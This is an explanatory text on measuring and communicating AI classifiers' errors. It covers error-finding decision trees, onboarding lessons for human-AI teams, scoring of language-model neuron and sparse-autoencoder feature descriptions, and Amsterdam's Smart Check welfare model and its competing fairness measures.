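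### A decision tree that predicts errors

Cabrera and colleagues themselves chose the groups where the classifier performs poorly. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022) describes a way to find such groups automatically when the data are in a table with named features.

The method needs a trained classifier, labelled cases that weren't used to train it, and a measure of performance such as accuracy or precision. It tries every possible cut-off value for every feature. Each cut-off divides the cases into two groups, and the method calculates the classifier's performance on each. It keeps the split with the largest difference in performance, then repeats the search within each group until it reaches a set depth or the groups become too small. The result is a decision tree whose branches describe where the classifier does well or badly.

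In one example, a classifier gets six of ten cases right. Splitting the cases at zero on their only feature gives two groups of five, with accuracies of 40% and 80%. An ordinary decision tree could find this split by learning to predict whether each answer is right. It couldn't do the same for precision, because a single case doesn't have one. PERFEX recalculates the chosen measure for each candidate group, so an auditor who cares about missed cases could choose the false negative rate.

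The groups must be large enough for the figures to mean something. To get a 95% interval no wider than D for accuracy, a group needs at least this many cases:

n = 1.96² / D²

An interval 10 percentage points wide requires 384 cases. Estimating the classifier's precision requires more, because only flagged cases count. If the classifier flags 15% of cases, a group needs about 2,560 members to contain 384 flagged ones.

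The program turns each branch into a sentence. One example from Walraven and colleagues gives an accuracy of 68% for the 134 cases whose length is between 10.77 and 12.39. Someone would have to rewrite this sentence for lay users. The true accuracy for this group could also plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%. As in the JANUS audits, a long search can find performance gaps that are due to chance, so Walraven and colleagues recalculate each group's performance on a separate set of cases.

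People can understand the conditions only if they understand the features used in them. Most people can understand a rule about patients over seventy, but not one about the brightness of pixel 4,018.

### Lessons in when to use the AI

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also works for photos and text. It looks for the kinds of cases where people use the AI badly, which aren't always those where the AI is weak. For example, if the AI is wrong about a third of night-time photos but people on their own are wrong about half, telling them to ignore the AI on those photos would lead to more mistakes.

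The researchers first need to know how people behave without training. They ask people to do the task alone and then with the AI, and record when they use its answer. A program then searches for regions, groups of similar cases for which it can give the same advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". It scores each possible region by

gain = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make by following the advice

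Suppose people make 28 mistakes on 100 night-time photos because they rarely use the AI, which would make only 18. Advising them to use it for such photos has a gain of 10 avoided mistakes.

The program defines a region by representing each case as an embedding, as Domino does, and choosing a central point and a distance from it. It adjusts both to increase the gain, while keeping the region's size within set limits and requiring the advice to suit a minimum share of the region's cases. It then adds more regions one at a time.

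A language model writes a first description from captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside it. The program then finds the outside case that best matches the description and the inside case that matches it worst. It gives both to the model to improve the description, and repeats the process. In one example, a region contained night-time photos of highways without cars. The first description left out the lack of cars, because captions rarely mention what is missing. After the program found a busy city street that also matched fairly well, the model revised the description to include uncongested traffic.

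Giving the language model cases from outside the region helps prevent descriptions that are too broad. For a set of photos containing apples, it generated "fruit" when given only those photos, and "apple" when also given photos from outside the set.

Finally, people learn about the regions in short lessons. In each lesson, they try one case, using the AI's answer if they wish, and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, the advice, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

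The experiments tested this on people recruited online. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photos taken from cars, with 50 people in each group. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI. During the test, some participants saw the relevant advice next to each case, either after the lessons or instead of them.

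| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and advice during the test | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, after lessons and with advice during the test | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved people's accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons. People also answered faster, in 5.9 seconds per photo instead of 7.8. Compared with people working alone, the gain was 4.1 points, which falls just short of significance judging by the reported standard errors.

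It isn't clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on cases from regions that Domino had found, but saw no descriptions or advice, and scored 80.4%. This was not a significant improvement over using the AI without training, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the gain from their own lessons. But the two kinds of lessons differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Combining lessons and advice also produced a lower score than either alone, so differences of a few points in this table are weak evidence.

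The regions may also be inaccurate about where the AI fails. In a separate test, the researchers simulated an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, and measured how closely the regions matched them. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, the regions scored 0.02 for the road photos, 0.07 for everyday photos and 0.17 for the exam questions. Advice can still be useful if a region is only roughly right, but people shouldn't treat the region's description as a precise account of the AI's weaknesses.

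The lessons had no effect on people's performance on the exam questions. People had far less knowledge than the AI, so they had little reason to ignore its advice. In its one-sentence explanations, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that the question was unclear, so people already had a warning in some of the cases where they needed one. Advice without lessons lowered accuracy by 5 points, but this was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

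Everyone in these tests, trained or not, received a card with basic facts about the AI. The card for traffic lights gave an accuracy of 86% on photos without a traffic light and 62% on those with one to four. The false positive rate was therefore 14%, and the AI missed 38% of the photos with one to four lights. People can't apply these rates directly because, like a judge with a COMPAS score, they don't yet know the true answer. If half the photos contain one to four lights and the rest contain none, the AI is right 82% of the time when it reports a light and 69% when it reports none. With those two figures, people would know which answers to check more carefully.

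People find it hard to write such lessons for themselves. In an earlier study, participants looked at cases where a simulated AI did much better or worse than people and described what the cases had in common. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards.

### Explanations that make mistakes look reasonable

Warnings describe groups of cases. A more common approach is to explain each answer and hope that people notice bad explanations, but this requires them to know what a good one looks like. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested whether people can spot bad explanations in an unfamiliar subject.

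In one experiment, 96 English speakers judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were the familiar Arabic numerals, and half were from Kannada, a language of southern India. Participants first saw the standard form of each digit, then 42 handwritten ones, 18 of which the network had misread. Each handwritten digit appeared with the three most similar examples from the training data, which served as an explanation of the network's answer.

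| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Misreadings that people spotted | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for misreadings (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

These percentages exclude answers at the midpoint of the scale, so people who gave a non-neutral answer about a misread Kannada digit accepted the mistake more often than not. They still found the explanations moderately helpful. People who grew up with Arabic numerals know how much a handwritten 2 can differ from a printed one and still be a 2. For people without this knowledge of a script, three similar-looking examples can make a mistake seem reasonable.

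Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people spot mistakes on unfamiliar digits. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no comparison group without explanations. It does show that providing explanations wasn't enough.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) included such a group in an earlier series of experiments, but used only familiar digits. Ford and Keane report that explanations in those experiments made people judge misreadings less harshly, although people still recognised them as mistakes. Trust also fell as people saw more errors. Making errors seem more forgivable is the wrong effect if the goal is to help users catch them.

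Explanations can also slow users down. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for people whose software depends on free code that others maintain. Maintainers sometimes fix a security flaw without announcing it, so the tool checks each change and flags those that look like such fixes. It also writes a sentence describing the type of flaw, its cause, how an attacker could exploit it and the possible damage.

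Sun and colleagues gave ten software-security students six changes that the tool had flagged, four correctly and two wrongly. Five students saw only the flags, and five also saw the explanations.

| | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags: right decisions | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct flags: average time | 106 seconds | 127 seconds |
| False positives: right decisions | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
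| False positives: average time | 148 seconds | 139 seconds |

On false positives, the group with explanations took about nine seconds longer per change and made one more right decision. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, and the study, with ten people and two false positives, was too small to settle much. These students also weren't lay users. But video recordings suggested that the irrelevant explanations confused people, so they needed longer to reject the flag.

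The tool's design makes this problem likely. One model decides whether to flag a change, and another writes the explanation. The second model was trained only on changes that fixed flaws, so it had no examples of what to write when there is no flaw. For one harmless change, it described an information leak caused by a failure to initialise certain structures. That description doesn't explain why the first model flagged the change, so studying it won't reveal what went wrong.

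The students saw no false negatives. Sun and colleagues argue that software maintainers care more about false alarms because they have too many changes to check. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared assistants tuned to avoid either false positives or false negatives. Cabrera and colleagues cite that work as evidence that an AI's stated and perceived accuracy can influence how much people rely on it. Users can look at a false positive and reject it, but a false negative often gives them nothing to look at. Warnings about what a classifier tends to miss may therefore be more valuable, even if users complain more about false alarms.

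### How people explain a misread image

Another way to explain a mistake is to show how the image would have to change for the classifier to get it right. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make such explanations for misread digits and simple drawings, and compared these explanations with the output of several programs.

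A standard program looks for the smallest change that works. It searches for an altered image that minimises

(score for the desired label − target score)² + λ × total change in the pixels

The first part rewards moving the classifier's score towards the target, and the second penalises changing the image. The number λ sets the balance between them. The smallest successful change may be too slight for a person to see.

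People instead made larger changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the right category. Suppose a classifier mistakes a handwritten 4 for a 9 because the top is nearly closed. The program might lighten a few scattered pixels until the answer changes, whereas a person would probably redraw the 4 with a wide gap at the top.

Delaney and colleagues take this as evidence that the programs' explanations aren't the kind people find plausible. That is a good reason to doubt that lay users will learn much from them. However, the person's drawing mainly shows what a clear 4 looks like to people. The classifier might still classify it as a 9, and one would have to run it to find out. The scattered pixels are a strange explanation, but if the program works correctly, changing them changes the classifier's answer. Making machine explanations more like human ones could therefore make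 them easier to accept without making them more faithful to the classifier.

### Knowing when to distrust a model, and knowing how it reasons

Cabrera and colleagues distinguish between describing what an AI tends to do and explaining why it does it. An example from Walraven and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. Each case has two features, x and y, and a true label of red or blue. The classifier answers "red" if x is below 20 and "blue" otherwise, and ignores y. The researchers swapped some labels among the cases with a high y, so PERFEX correctly reports that the classifier is right about all 200 cases where y is at most 10.96, and about 72% of the 100 cases where it is higher.

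Suppose that one person knows only PERFEX's warning and another knows only the classifier's rule:

| | Knows the warning | Knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can predict the classifier's answer from x and y | No | Always |
| Knows which answers to double-check | Yes | No |

The person with the rule would get a perfect score on a simulation test but wouldn't know when to be careful. The person with the warning would know that, but might wrongly conclude that a high y confuses the classifier. The accuracy results in the experiments with warnings and lessons show how well people used an AI, not whether they understood how it worked.

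Some people look for a more general pattern without any help. One participant in the bird task, who had received no warnings, noticed that the AI usually got the type of bird right but could get the exact species wrong. This pattern covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and could also have helped with a third pair of similar birds. But it only describes the AI's mistakes, not which parts of the photo the AI used.

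Lay users may not notice what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for a program that predicts the risk of disease from seven measurements. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation confirmed or contradicted one statement and gave no information about the other.

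| Explanation | Right about what it says | Right that it doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of predictions for different values of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.)

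For three of the explanations, people recognised what was left out less often than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. The chart and the map were the easiest to understand and also the most likely to mislead. One statement about the chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the chart showed how important each measurement was, not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. People who wrongly thought they could answer such questions about the chart were more confident than those who realised they couldn't.

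Xuan and colleagues did not test warnings about errors, but such warnings could easily lead to the same mistake. Users can't tell from "This program is right about 20% of woodpeckers" why the program fails or whether they can trust it on other birds. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits openly. An auditor could also try a draft notice on a few dozen people, asking each person one question that can be answered from the notice and one that can't. If most people answer both with confidence, the notice needs rewriting.

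## Descriptions of neurons in language models, tested by their errors

Like a classifier, an explanation can be tested by counting the cases it gets wrong. Researchers have done this on a large scale for short descriptions of parts of language models, such as "this neuron responds to years".

### A sentence as a classifier

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes thousands of numbers for each one. A neuron computes one of these numbers and is active on a token if that number is above zero. Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, so researchers often study learned features instead. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn thousands or millions of features and rebuild the model's numbers from only a few of them at a time. They hope that each feature stands for one thing.

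Language models have far too many neurons and features for people to describe, so language models also write the descriptions. A program runs the model being studied on a lot of text, collects passages that activate a particular neuron and marks the words responsible. Another language model then reads these passages and writes a phrase that describes the marked words.

This phrase can serve as a classifier of text. It flags every passage that fits it, and the true label is whether the passage activates the neuron. A false positive is a passage that fits the description but leaves the neuron inactive, and a false negative is one that activates the neuron but doesn't fit. Here are invented counts for the description "days of the week", tested on 200 sentences:

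| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a day of the week | 32 (correct flags) | 18 (false positives) | 50 |
| Does not mention one | 32 (false negatives) | 118 (correct non-flags) | 150 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

Precision is 32/50, or 64%. Studies of descriptions usually report recall, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, instead of the false negative rate. Here it is 32/64, or 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

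F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / 1.14 = 0.56

The description is right about 75% of the sentences, but it accounts for only half of those that activate the neuron.

### Early results on GPT-2

In 2023, Bills and colleagues published GPT-4's descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model from OpenAI. They scored each description by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

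In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted each description and put them into sentences. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fitted the description. They then checked the test sentences by hand.

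These descriptions, supposedly the best 0.6%, averaged 64% precision and 50% recall, the same as in the invented example. Within this group, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, though the narrow range of scores makes any connection harder to see.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a high simulation score. Bills and colleagues had calculated this score from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001", only a passage containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 5%, so the description will usually get a perfect score.

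Some of the errors suggested better descriptions. The neuron described as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", which made these false negatives. The false positives included days that did not come after "on", where the neuron was inactive. Together, these errors suggest a description like "days and websites after the word 'on'", which one could test on new sentences.

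Another neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced words such as "minor" and "tiny" with "major" and "enormous", the neuron was about as active as before. But most false negatives had no clear relation to the description, although they often shared a topic. Such a neuron probably responds to several things, so no single phrase will describe it well.

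The counts also depend on how readers interpret the descriptions. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron is inactive on "mozzarella", one reader would call this a false positive, while another would say the description doesn't cover cheese. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of the test.

The test described so far is observational and checks when a neuron is active. Huang and colleagues also ran an intervention test, which checks whether the model uses the neuron as the description suggests. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The test records a neuron's value while the model processes "The year after 2000 is", then inserts that value while the model processes the sentence about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

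They did this for groups of neurons with similar descriptions, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, places and other subjects. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons that the researchers selected by measuring directly which ones tracked the subject had much more effect. Some neurons therefore did carry the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones.

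The researchers never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected. This is evidence against treating a neuron's description as an explanation of how the model gets its answers. It is weaker evidence that a given description is wrong about when the neuron is active, because the model may spread one subject over hundreds of neurons.

### Scoring descriptions by the million

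In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed cheaper scoring methods that treat a description as a classifier. In their main comparisons, they tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature, some only weakly, and 100 that didn't. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are marked, and the language model decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.

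The median accuracy was 74% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, while random descriptions got 51%. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of the descriptions, compared with 0.60 for simulation, which costs at least five times as much.

The two methods can give very different scores. A description that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 90% on fuzzing but only 43% on detection. Once somebody has marked "is" in a sentence, it's easy to see that it's a linking verb. But so many passages contain linking verbs that the description hardly helps predict which passages will activate the feature.

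Descriptions involve the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives as thresholds do. If the language model is given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, its description tends to be narrow. One such description, about buffers that separate or protect things, scored 74% on detection. With a wider range of passages, the language model identified that the feature also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 93%. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the wider range produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, compared with 89% for the narrow one.

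As with the clinic's classifier, precision would be lower where positives are rarer. Half the test passages activate the feature, but most features are active in less than 0.1% of text. If a description fits 75% of the passages that activate such a feature and 25% of the others, its precision is 75% on the test but at most about 0.3% on ordinary text.

Balanced tests can also make F1 misleading. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) calculates F1 from 50 passages that activate a feature and 50 that don't. On such a test, the useless description "any text" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 0.67. That is higher than the 0.56 in Huang and colleagues' study, so F1 scores from different kinds of test aren't comparable.

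Random passages are also easy to rule out. If a feature responds to "bank" only when the word refers to a river, the description "the word 'bank'" is too broad, but it will produce few false positives on random passages because few of them contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features as harder cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also recommends checking whether a description fits unrelated features equally well.

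### Features that miss their own subject

When a passage fits a description but doesn't activate the feature, either the description is too broad or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two causes by testing features without using a description. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones and measured the share of new passages that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

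Of the features tested in a large autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A feature that is active on 80% of similar text would be active on half or fewer of ten passages about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82, but it can't explain the 23.

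People who didn't know where the passages came from compared them with a feature's original examples. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from those examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. So the new passages weren't the cause of the failures. But the researchers had excluded about four-fifths of the features they first sampled, because those features were rarely active or didn't respond to shortened passages. The results may therefore apply mostly to simpler features.

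One known cause of errors in these descriptions is that a specific feature can activate in place of a more general one. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there. Someone who described the first feature as "mathematics" after reading examples that activate it would have no reason to suspect this.

This could be dangerous if a company used a feature described as "harmful requests" as an alarm. A harmful request that doesn't activate the feature is a false positive for the description, because it fits the description, but a false negative for the alarm, which misses it.

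A feature can also be a by-product of the autoencoder's training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same model, each from a different random starting point. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in another run. They trace this to a single pattern that accounts for 97% of the variation in the numbers the autoencoder has to rebuild. Each run rebuilds this pattern from a different mixture of features.

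When the pattern was handled separately, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred in the models with this problem. In two Gemma models, most of the top 50 features had recurred even without this step. But an accurate description of a feature that appears in only one run may explain more about the autoencoder than about the language model.

### When the yardstick is wrong

A newer approach is to train a language model to write descriptions directly from its own features, without reading any passages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using existing machine-written descriptions as the correct answers. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how closely each new description matched the existing one. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

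The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, to find out what had gone wrong:

| Source of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| The existing description was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
| The trained model made a mistake | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge made a mistake | 11% |

In one case, the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained model described it as active on phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, which seems right. This description scored zero because the existing one was about technical terms for computational processes.

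In their text, Li and colleagues also count the rare features as the trained model's errors, which would bring the model's share of the zero scores to 45%. Even so, more than half of the zero scores came from the standard used for scoring. The trained model's descriptions also predicted when features were active slightly better than the existing descriptions it had learned from, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.43.

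The judge was only moderately reliable. A person and the judge each compared 100 pairs of descriptions. They agreed exactly on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on only three. The paper's headline figure of 81% agreement includes partial credit for near-agreement.

The researchers rechecked only the apparent failures, as Luschi and colleagues did with their reports about medical devices. They would therefore have missed any wrong description that got the top score by matching an equally wrong existing one. A model trained on the existing descriptions may well reproduce some of their mistakes.

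*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to improve the standard of comparison by first filtering out poor existing descriptions. A language model rates how well each description fits its passages, with instructions to be wary of vague phrases such as "things" and "important words". This should help, but the filter can make mistakes. It also removes features that have no simple description, so high scores afterwards apply to the easier features that remain.

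### Predicting a cancer classifier from its explanation

One can test an explanation of a whole classifier in much the same way. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a model that estimates the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images of tissue. It used a simulation test with a language model, GPT-4o, in place of a person. GPT-4o described a small patch of tissue, read an explanation of the model and predicted whether the model would give the patch a high or low risk.

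They compared a detailed explanation, based on earlier analyses of the model, with a crude one and two deliberately bad ones. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tumour cells lower the score, immune cells raise it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
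| Detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The reversed explanation is a useful control because GPT-4o presumably already associates tumour cells with bad outcomes, so it might have predicted high risks for them whatever explanation it received. But its predictions were mostly wrong when it received the reversed explanation, so they were based on the explanation.

The detailed explanation did no better than the crude one on the full set, and its lead on the extreme patches was well within the margin of error, so the test doesn't support the extra details. GPT-4o's limited skill at reading tissue may have lowered the scores of both explanations.

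The researchers also tested three of the detailed explanation's claims by moving a window across the tissue to bring a new structure into view and checking how the risk score changed. Fat cells among the tumour cells raised the score, as claimed. Healthy glands were supposed to lower it but often raised it. Immune cells raised it in one place but coincided with low scores in many others. Moving the window also pushes something out of view on the other side, so this test doesn't isolate a structure's effect as well as editing that structure alone would. Still, the results cast doubt on parts of an explanation that looked fairly good by its overall score.

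### What the neuron does to the output

Most of these scores measure when a neuron or feature is active, but what it does to the rest of the model is a separate question. The survey on sparse autoencoders points out that a feature might predict sentiment, help people steer the sentiment of the model's writing, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment, and that each claim needs a different test:

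| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on positive reviews | Compare its activity on positive and negative reviews |
| It makes the model write positively | Raise its value and read what the model writes |
| The model uses it to judge whether a review is positive | Insert its value from another review and see whether the judgement changes |

A description can pass the first test and fail the others. A neuron may be active on every year in a text while later parts of the model don't use its output. Huang and colleagues note that two neurons described as "numerical values" may also have different functions, since one might detect numbers while the other compares them.

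A feature's effect on the output can also be much easier to describe than what activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, for example after "The scandal badly damaged the company's". These passages have little else in common, so it's hard to describe what activates the feature, and its detection score was only 0.6.

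To find such cases, they change a feature while the model is writing and have another language model read the result. The score is how much more likely the description seems to that second model after reading the altered text than after reading ordinary text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A low score for a description of a feature's input may therefore just mean that the description should have covered its output instead. Changing a concept served a similar purpose in the earlier section on CB-SLICE, but people had chosen those concepts in advance.

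### What a lay reader can't see

"This neuron responds to days of the week" is easy to understand, and a lay reader will probably take it to mean that the neuron responds to all days and nothing else. Xuan and colleagues found that people often fail to notice what an explanation leaves out, and nothing in the description suggests that anything is missing. A score of 0.56 beside it wouldn't help much, because to interpret it readers would need to know about precision, recall and how somebody chose the test sentences.

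Plain counts would be better. For the invented example, they could read: "The neuron was active on 32 of 50 sentences that mention a day. It was also active on 32 sentences that don't." A reader can then tell that the description is both too broad and too narrow. Some readers could even guess a better description if they also saw one example of each error, such as a day without "on" before it and the phrase "on Facebook".

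Readers still couldn't tell whether the test sentences were hard enough, whether the judge was reliable or whether the neuron has any effect on the model's answers. An auditor with access to the model can check all three, starting with a few dozen sentences written to find cases where the description is wrong.

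## Amsterdam's welfare model and European law: what claimants and auditors are told

When a city uses a classifier to choose whom to investigate, a false positive can lead an official to go through an innocent person's bank statements, whereas a wrong description of a neuron rarely hurts anyone. The person under investigation and an outside auditor both have reason to ask about the model's errors, but they receive very different answers. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a good case for comparing these answers because the city let outsiders examine it unusually closely.

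Smart Check selected welfare applications for investigation. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and published the findings in 2025.

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often, and expected to save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance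 Fairer* (2025) adds that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. It learns a separate curve for each feature, which turns the feature's value into points, and adds up the points:

score = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

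(Such models can also include terms for pairs of features.) A standard formula then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The model's 15 features included earlier applications for benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

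Here is an invented applicant, whom we can call Sanne:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.3 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.5 |
| Earlier benefits | +0.4 |
| Assets | +0.1 |
| The other twelve features together | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 |

A total of 0.5 converts to a score of 0.62, so Smart Check flags her. These points are the model's own calculation, so they don't raise the doubts about faithfulness that the ovarian model's SHAP values did. But they can't show whether having three addresses is a good reason for suspicion.

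The model learned its curves from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had unfairly judged some group more harshly than others, the model could learn the same bias. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### What the claimants' council objected to

In autumn 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-person advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age, but it did not accept the project itself. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

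One of the council's arguments was that the algorithm was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. With a base rate that low, most flags can be wrong even if the model misses few cases, as in the clinic example. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and that caseworkers wrongly flag people too.

Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worried that errors would become harder to correct because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls".

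The city went ahead with Smart Check although the council had asked it to stop. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the council with "valuable input", but doesn't mention the council's request.

### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

Lighthouse Reports published rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model. These are the numbers that follow from them for 1,000 people in each group:

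| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 209 | 354 |
| False positives | 137 | 177 |
| False negatives | 261 | 243 |
| Correct non-flags | 393 | 226 |
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 33% |

About half of these people were truly worth investigating, as in the training data, so the rates would not carry over to ordinary applicants.

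The model looks biased against non-Dutch people by the first three measures in the lower half of the table, and against Dutch people by the fourth. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between error measures. The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

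The third measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and Lighthouse Reports sometimes uses the same name for both. They are connected by the base rate:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The base rate in these figures was 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group could therefore be wrongly flagged, which made the gap look smaller on the city's measure. Among people who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch people were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch people, but the city's measure gives a ratio of only 1.3. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of each group would pass the city's test perfectly, yet at these base rates its false positive rates would be 37% for non-Dutch people and 28% for Dutch people. Among ordinary applicants, few of whom have done anything wrong, the two measures would give nearly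 the same result.

### Reweighting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

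To correct the model's bias against non-Western applicants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that the training data contain 100 people from each background:

| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
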